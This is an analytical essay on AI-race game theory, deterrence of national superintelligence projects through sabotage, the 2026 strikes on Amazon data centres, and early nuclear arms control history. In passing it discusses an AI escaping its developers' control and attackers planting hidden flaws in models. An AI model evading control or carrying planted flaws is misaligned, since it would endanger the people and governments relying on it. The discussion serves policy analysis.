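In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition for telling the games apart. They model two identical countries that each choose a steady or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger. A steady country facing an accelerating one finishes first with probability x, which is less than half.

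A country that accelerates while its rival stays steady raises its own chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 produces a stag hunt, so both games are possible despite the report's title.

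Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until it arrives, both earn returns from ordinary progress. With c set to 1, a racer comes out ahead by 1 when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, restraint is stable as long as the steady pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace must earn at least 1 more per round. The steady pace is unlikely to earn more at all, since companies with better models usually attract more customers.

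Countries that can react to each other can also sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is far off and both countries earn more from steady progress than from a joint race. It weakens as AGI approaches, since a country that cheats may win before the punishment starts. Forecasts of earlier AGI therefore make agreements harder to keep in this model, even if they also make leaders more worried.

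### When racing is the best reply to a racing rival

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a player who is sure that the other will race should also race. This holds only for certain payoffs, so a rival's refusal of every agreement does not by itself settle whether a state should race.

In this example, the leading state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at v, which equals 1 − e in the Armstrong model. The probabilities are invented for illustration. If both states race, the risk of disaster is 0.4 and the leader has a 0.6 chance of finishing first. If only the rival races, the risk is 0.3 and the rival is certain to finish first.

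Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4v), or 0.36 + 0.24v, while holding back is worth 0.7v. The two are equal when v is about 0.78, so the leader should race if it values a safe rival victory at less than that and hold back if it values one at more. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be worse than disaster has a negative v and should always race.

The threshold depends heavily on how much danger the leader adds by joining in:

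| Risk of disaster if both race | Race if v is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 |

The threshold depends less on the leader's chance of winning. With the risk back at 0.4, raising that chance from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.84. A government deciding whether to start a national project would therefore learn more from a good estimate of the added danger than from a precise measurement of its lead.

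In the top row of the table, the leader adds no danger by racing, so it should race unless it is indifferent to who wins. Abraham and colleagues build this case into their model by assuming that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole cost c. Once the rival accelerates, the leader pays c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice and racing is always the better reply. They list this assumption as a limitation. In the numerical example above, holding back would be the better reply if a second racer added a further cost of more than 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

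In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which the danger depends on who wins. If a state that races reaches superintelligence first, it has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win but faces no such risk if it does. They then calculate how bad loss of control would have to be, compared with the value of a safe victory, before each state would pause.

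The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest in which the more capable side usually wins. The chances of winning apply when both states follow the same policy.

| State | Chance of winning | Pauses if the rival pauses, when the cost is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 |
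| Laggard | 20% | 3.1 | 14.8 |

A rival's refusal makes a large difference when the two states are evenly matched. A government that thinks loss of control is five times as bad as victory is good would pause only if its rival did too. A clear leader would pause at a much lower ratio of harm to benefit. At a ratio of five, it would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard, seeing this, would prefer to pause too. At a ratio of three, the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". At a ratio of two, both would race.

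This supports restraint by a leader that is well ahead and very worried about the risk, but the model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that "pauses" can still win and then build superintelligence with no risk, which is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, American polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. None of this evidence measures how a government weighs the danger against winning, and the White House's rejection of global AI governance in February 2026 is evidence against their claim.

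A dynamic model gives a leader another reason to slow down when its rival will not. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

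The model has three ranges of danger. When the danger is low, the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown. In a middle range, both racing and "pacing" (keeping AI level with safety research) are equilibria. When the danger is high, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, speeding up safety research from half to three-quarters of the maximum speed of AI development halves the two levels of danger that separate these ranges. Funding safety research could therefore make restraint possible even if the rival's attitude does not change.

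In the middle range, a leader does better to race if its rival always races, though sometimes only slightly. In one example, a company with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, by keeping to the safe pace until its rival catches up and then racing. In the high range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does. It gives up part of its lead to avoid some danger, which is the trade Aschenbrenner hoped a large lead would allow.

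### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues reached a surprising result about information: teams that know more about their own and each other's capabilities may take more risks. They compare three cases. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | m | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
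|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every case compared, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it expects to need them. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it, so it takes few precautions when the gap is narrow.

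The model's ignorance case is now rather unrealistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it fitted the AI research of 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Today rivals can test each other's released models, but the systems inside the laboratories remain partly hidden, so the real situation is somewhere between the last two columns.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model by adding luck, so a stronger state is more likely to win but can still lose. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of victory, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

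In the main simulation, the ranking reverses at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a state has roughly a 65% chance of winning if its performance lead is a tenth of what it would gain by dropping all its precautions. An intelligence explosion could push decisiveness above that level, and publishing exactly how close the rivals are could then make the race worse.

The Cold War provides examples of both dangers. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while the real numbers stayed secret. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik created the opposite problem by showing that the two countries were close. The United States gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite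 four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

Two other results from the same model are discouraging for a leader with a hostile rival. If the losing side's work can also cause a disaster, both sides spend less on safety, because each benefits less from its own precautions. If one state minds disaster less than the other, the more careful state also cuts its precautions to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disaster less than democracies do, but they assume this rather than demonstrate it for AI.

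A wide lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a larger gap raises the risk if the rivals are very hostile and lowers it otherwise. A national project that widened the American lead while making China more hostile could therefore increase the risk.

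One remedy, modeled in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), is for the leader to share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate.

These results are compatible with the case for verification, because they concern knowledge of a rival's capability, while inspections can also reveal its conduct. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, states choose their precautions once and cannot make a deal, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. When states can respond to each other over time, knowing that a rival is keeping its promise gives them a reason to keep theirs. Inspections that confirmed whether a state was under an agreed limit, without showing how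 far it could get if it broke the agreement, would provide the more useful knowledge with less danger.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a deal to develop AI no faster than safety research advances is weaker when companies are slow to detect a rival's progress. Suppose companies see each other's AI only when it is released, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. A company that secretly races for six months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards. When the danger is in the middle range and below a certain ceiling, the deal survives only if the delay in detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. A national project would tend to lengthen it, because governments keep military research secret.

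*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies, each unsure whether the other is rational or will keep racing regardless. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the companies may stop at once or race to the end. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Quicker detection can backfire at the intermediate level. If a company will learn almost at once that its rival has stopped, it can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. With very fast detection, the problem goes away again. Stopping is permanent in this model, so stopping first is risky. A leader that can resume work within days takes a much smaller risk, so a state that wants to test a doubtful rival should choose a pause it can reverse.

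### The payoffs that the models take for granted

None of these models can estimate how bad a rival's victory would be or how likely a government's own scientists are to lose control. Both are assumptions, and supporters and critics of racing disagree about them.

A model's conclusion sometimes follows directly from its choice of payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out disaster, so safety work only slows a country down, and both countries cut it to the minimum. Roussel and colleagues put no upper limit on the harm from disaster, and both states pause when that harm is large enough. Root (2026) analyzes a series of models for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that conditions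 for cooperation could appear once shared risks build up.

The same disagreement could divide a single government. Suppose two advisers accept all the probabilities in the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of winning and a disaster risk of 0.4 from racing and 0.3 from holding back. One expects a victorious rival to dictate terms and sets v at 0.5, which makes racing worth 0.48 and holding back 0.35. The other thinks nuclear weapons would protect the country's independence and sets v at 0.9, which makes racing worth about 0.58 and holding back 0.63. They would give the president opposite advice, and more calculation would not resolve the disagreement because it is about the value of v.

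A government cannot directly observe its rival's payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but a government that thinks it is in a stag hunt may face one that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance would then fail, because the rival would race even if it fully trusted the first government to hold back.

The models by Armstrong, Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues also leave out possibilities that matter for a national project. The losing side cannot bomb a data centre or steal an AI model. The race ends when somebody wins, so the leader never has to deal with a rival's own superintelligence a few months later. Adding attacks, or a second system that the winner could not stop, would lower the value of racing. The effect of adding theft is less clear, because it would shrink the leader's advantage but also let the rival keep racing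 by using the leader's work.

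## Whether rivals would sabotage or attack a national project

Leaders who expect a rival's national project to leave their country permanently subordinate have a reason to stop it before it succeeds. They would see each sign of progress as leaving them less time to act.

Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that international pressure would no longer constrain a country with a decisive advantage. As one remedy, Delaney considers building a rule into the AI that it must never help to overthrow a foreign government. Washington might not want to accept that limit, and Beijing would have to believe that the rule existed and worked.

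Chinese leaders would have reason to fear the project's failure as well as its success, since an AI that escaped American control could destroy China too.

### From spying to strikes

Conflict would probably begin with espionage, which is already routine. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even when little is at stake, intelligence agencies spy on competitors' technology and military cyber commands prepare attacks on it. A rival that stole a finished model would directly narrow the project's lead and might not need to attack.

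If the gap kept growing, China's next step would be cyber sabotage to spoil a training run or damage equipment. Covert physical damage might follow, then open missile strikes on data centres and their power supplies, and in the worst case nuclear strikes. Delaney ranks China's options in roughly this order and thinks the more violent ones are much less likely.

An attacker has good reasons to start with something small, such as a cyberattack, which it can deny and which still gives the other side a chance to back down. But a small attack also alerts the target, which can move its work to better-protected sites and leave the attacker with only harsher options. Rendall and colleagues also warn that, after a covert attack, a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, in which case both sides could expect to win.

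### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage anyway and want governments to organise this threat so that it helps keep the peace. Each government would say which kinds of project alarmed it, respond to those projects in steps, starting with mild interference, avoid heavily fortifying its own data centres, and move towards mutual inspection.

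TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* illustrates how the United States might respond to a rival's lead. If Beijing were ahead and close to AI that could improve itself, Washington would face a national emergency and might threaten sabotage rather than give way.

This is also why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the kind of "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that the U.S.-China Commission recommended. Such a plan assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk that a careless project destroys everyone, without trying to stop it. The three still want the United States to stay competitive in AI and to keep advanced chips from spreading.

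The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that MAD was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to strike first. He had already criticised the proposal with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

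Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or even require the victim to know who attacked. They add that it needs to hold for only some years, until states can verify each other's conduct.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. The main disputes are over whether a rival could see a dangerous project, recognise when to act, do enough damage to matter and keep the fighting limited.

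### What a rival could see

A national project would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are less sure this will last, because developers may learn to spread training across many sites or conceal it.

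A rival would not learn much about the AI from seeing the buildings that house it. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that a model can improve a great deal after training as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and intercepted conversations. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

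Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would improve visibility, because a state could use it to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that cannot tell whether its rival has crossed a line cannot convincingly threaten to attack it for doing so. The state would have to threaten something else, such as unrelated AI projects or even targets outside AI, and governments usually resist that sort of blackmail.

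Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but they do not show that MAIM would solve it. Government secrecy would make the problem worse. If a state hides how far its project has got, a nervous rival cannot tell that the project is still harmless and may assume it is dangerous.

### The moment to act

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI with no people involved, because this could set off an intelligence explosion.

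But AI development might reach that point gradually. Suppose AI does 60% of a laboratory's research this spring, 70% by summer and 80% by autumn. No single increase looks like a reason for war, and a rival that tolerated the last increase will find it hard to explain why it can't tolerate the next. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney.

Abecassis thinks a recursion could also outpace any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Drawing the line earlier would give more warning but would cover a lot of ordinary work, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research. Abecassis would draw it much earlier still, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of chips in data centres. Outsiders can monitor those, but a line that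 early would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

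These comparisons are less reassuring than they look because attacking a power grid or flying a warplane into foreign airspace is widely recognized as hostile, while training an AI model is normal business. A company could cross a vague line without knowing it, and its government might sincerely regard the response as unprovoked aggression.

### How much damage sabotage could do

Developers keep saved copies of a model as they train it, so a team that discovers sabotage can go back to an earlier copy and continue. Destroying the hardware by cyberattack is harder. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and sit in many buildings with different owners, and operators who notice an attack can turn off the power. As for missiles, Mazarr and the other RAND critics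 say neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Defenders of MAIM answer that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, that security at most laboratories is weak, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money, slowing it down even if nobody attacked. Delaney notes that an attacker could more cheaply plant a hidden flaw in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model in weapons, where a flaw would matter most.

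Abecassis also objects that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Whether delay is enough depends on the size of the lead. An attack that delayed the United States by six months would erase a six-month lead, at least temporarily, but would achieve little against a three-year lead. Sabotage therefore works best against a narrow lead, but the weaker side is also most likely to catch up without sabotage when the lead is narrow.

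Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. If the rival ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions.

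Abecassis thinks a threat strong enough to outweigh the prize would probably have to include punishment, meaning attacks on targets other than the AI project. Such a threat might frighten a government more, but it would be much more likely to start a general war.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to the Reuters report *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm.

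Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). The Associated Press gave the same account in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment.

Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, which cites the Uptime Institute's description of the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The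 US military also uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

In September Amazon said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Customers who had kept their data only in one of the UAE zones, or only in Bahrain, had lost it permanently. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

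Iran confirmed that it had meant to hit Amazon's cloud, and it threatened other data centres in the region. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The United States and Israel were already at war with Iran, so any response was part of the wider fighting, and it is still unclear how other governments would respond to an attack on data centres alone.

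The strikes support the claim that large data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. Delaney counts sabotage as serious if it sets back a country's AI development by at least six months, and some of the Amazon sites were down for longer than that. But many of Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere, and a national project with dozens of sites could do the same.

Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain are very weak evidence of whether China would attack an American project, or the reverse. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether to start a war. It was retaliating, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Both countries are close enough for Iran to reach with drones, and neither has nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear escalation, which would weigh most heavily on Chinese or American leaders, hardly affected Iran's decision.

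### Whether the fighting would stay limited

In 2018 an official review of American nuclear policy said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders who remembered this might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They add that the United States could exploit that fear by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

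Hendrycks and Khoja hope that steady communication and gradual steps would keep a conflict under control. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war. This may be difficult because, as the Amazon case shows, the same commercial cloud can serve banks, delivery firms and an army.

The sharpest disagreement is over how well to protect a project. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay somewhat vulnerable, so that a frightened rival can slow a project down without firing missiles. Delaney's list of measures for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr instead wants formal promises not to attack, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The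 AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

The better advice depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to arrive gradually and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would threaten China with total defeat. In that case, strong protection makes an attack pointless and everyone is safer. If the change is sudden and decisive, strong protection removes the rival's milder options and leaves it to choose between a missile attack and surrender.

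A national project built to win cannot easily stay vulnerable to sabotage or attack, because it needs security against theft, and the rival would see that security as preparation for a breakout.

### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what pushes states towards preventive war and applies this to AGI. A state might attack to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself. A later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI summarises its answer to whether AGI makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Researchers therefore face an awkward choice, because telling officials how important AGI is could make them more careful or more willing to attack.

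An example with invented numbers shows how much belief matters. Suppose Chinese leaders rate permanent subordination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 300, and they compare three kinds of attack on an American project. An attack is worth making if the average loss it would prevent is greater than the average loss from the added risk of nuclear war.

| Kind of attack | Chance of stopping the project | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if subordination is 50% likely | The same if subordination is certain |
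|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | 10% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Covert physical damage | 25% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Cyber sabotage could be worthwhile for a rival even though it usually fails, as long as it is very unlikely to lead to nuclear war. Missile strikes on American soil might well carry a risk of nuclear war above 20%, which would be too high even for leaders who were certain of defeat. Leaders who thought subordination was as bad as nuclear war would accept three times the risks in the table. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which a government risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain an advantage.

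Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does attack this effectively, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events will follow the course MAIM predicts.

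The same figures imply a 17% chance that China does this much damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most likely path to a larger war. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Halving the estimated chance of an effective attack would still give about 8%, a very high risk for a policy meant to make the world safer.

China does not seem close to such a decision now. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Russia may be more dangerous in one respect, because its AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state, with no prospect of catching up, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work.

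### The added danger from Taiwan

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

An American national project would need a growing supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. China could interrupt that supply by blockading or invading the island, without attacking American soil. Export controls might make China more willing to do this, because a country that cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips loses less if the factories stop. China would still risk a war with the United States and enormous damage to its own trade.

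A blockade of Taiwan would have to begin early to limit a project's computing power much, since it would not disable chips already in use. Suppose a project doubles its stock of chips every year and gets all its new ones from Taiwan. A blockade that began two years before the planned finish would leave the project with a quarter of the chips it had counted on, while one that began three months before would leave it with about 84%. Chinese leaders would therefore feel the most pressure to move against Taiwan early, when they had the least evidence that superintelligence was coming and were most likely to be fighting over a false alarm.

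War over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would then seem less outlandish, because the United States and China would already be fighting. The fear of starting a war, which is a national project's strongest protection, would no longer apply.

New chip factories outside Taiwan would eventually reduce the danger to the project's chip supply. But they take years to build, and until they opened, China would know that its chance to cut off that supply was running out.

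## What happened when nuclear and biological weapons rivals refused or cheated

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the kind of lead that supporters of a national AI project hope to win. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and went on to test its own in 1949. This is the closest precedent for a leading state whose rival will not cooperate, although it differs from the AI case in several ways.

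### A race with a rival that was not racing

The American bomb project started as a race. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the American and British governments to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. By September 1939 Germany had a uranium project, and its intellectual leader was Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive.

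They could not see how small the German effort was. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the German budget at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, roughly 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate. The German army withdrew from the work in 1942. That June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concluded that an atomic bomb was hopeless and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The Manhattan Project formally began two months later.

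Popp and colleagues think Germany never started a bomb programme. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the German scientists tried harder than this suggests, but agrees that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial work a bomb required.

The original American decision was still defensible. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, and nobody in Washington could rule that out. Continuing the project after the evidence changed is harder to defend. A US Army unit called Alsos followed the advancing troops to look for German nuclear work. In November 1944 its scientists read captured papers in Strasbourg and realised that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the reason for being there had gone, but almost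 everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

By then there were other reasons to continue the project. The war with Japan was continuing, officials wanted something to show for the money, and some of them were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Nobody had arranged in advance to stop the project, or even to require a new justification for it, if the German threat turned out to be imaginary.

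An AI project that began because of a race with China could likewise continue after the race turned out not to exist. The mistake should be easier to catch today, since Chinese companies publish papers and release models, while wartime Germany published nothing useful. But published models will not do much to reassure a government that fears a secret programme.

The Manhattan Project is also a partial exception to the rule that large projects are hard to hide. Its uranium plants at Oak Ridge used nearly 1% of the electricity generated in the United States, and by one estimate 485,000 people worked on the project at some point, about one American in 250. German intelligence apparently noticed none of it. Soviet intelligence learned much more because it had spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Given this history, Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the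 Atomic Bomb*, expects the key ideas behind advanced AI to leak even with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, so that rivals would stay close behind and leave the leader little time for safety work.

### The American offer

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how the United States came to make its offer in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They also thought that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Over the next 18 months officials wrote a series of plans. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

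The report assumed that inspections alone would not work, because a state that ran its own uranium plants could divert them to weapons too easily. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and carry out all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own facilities and bombs in stages.

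President Harry Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made the terms much tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a counter-proposal.

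| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | International ownership of mines and all dangerous work | International control of dangerous work, private mining and refining | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| First step | Gradual exchange of information | A survey of Soviet resources | American disarmament |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
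| Cheating | Early warning and cooperation | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |

The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to take the first serious risk. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its research and deposits before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs with no reliable way of checking that the Soviet Union was not building any.

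The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of their energy arguing over the veto, which hardly mattered because if a state broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and a UN veto could not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him no room to drop the demand. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost hope by the middle of the year, and from then on both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda.

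### Whether the refusal was inevitable

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, did not much fear an arms race and would not admit foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb because the army had shrunk after the war and could not have defended Western Europe without it.

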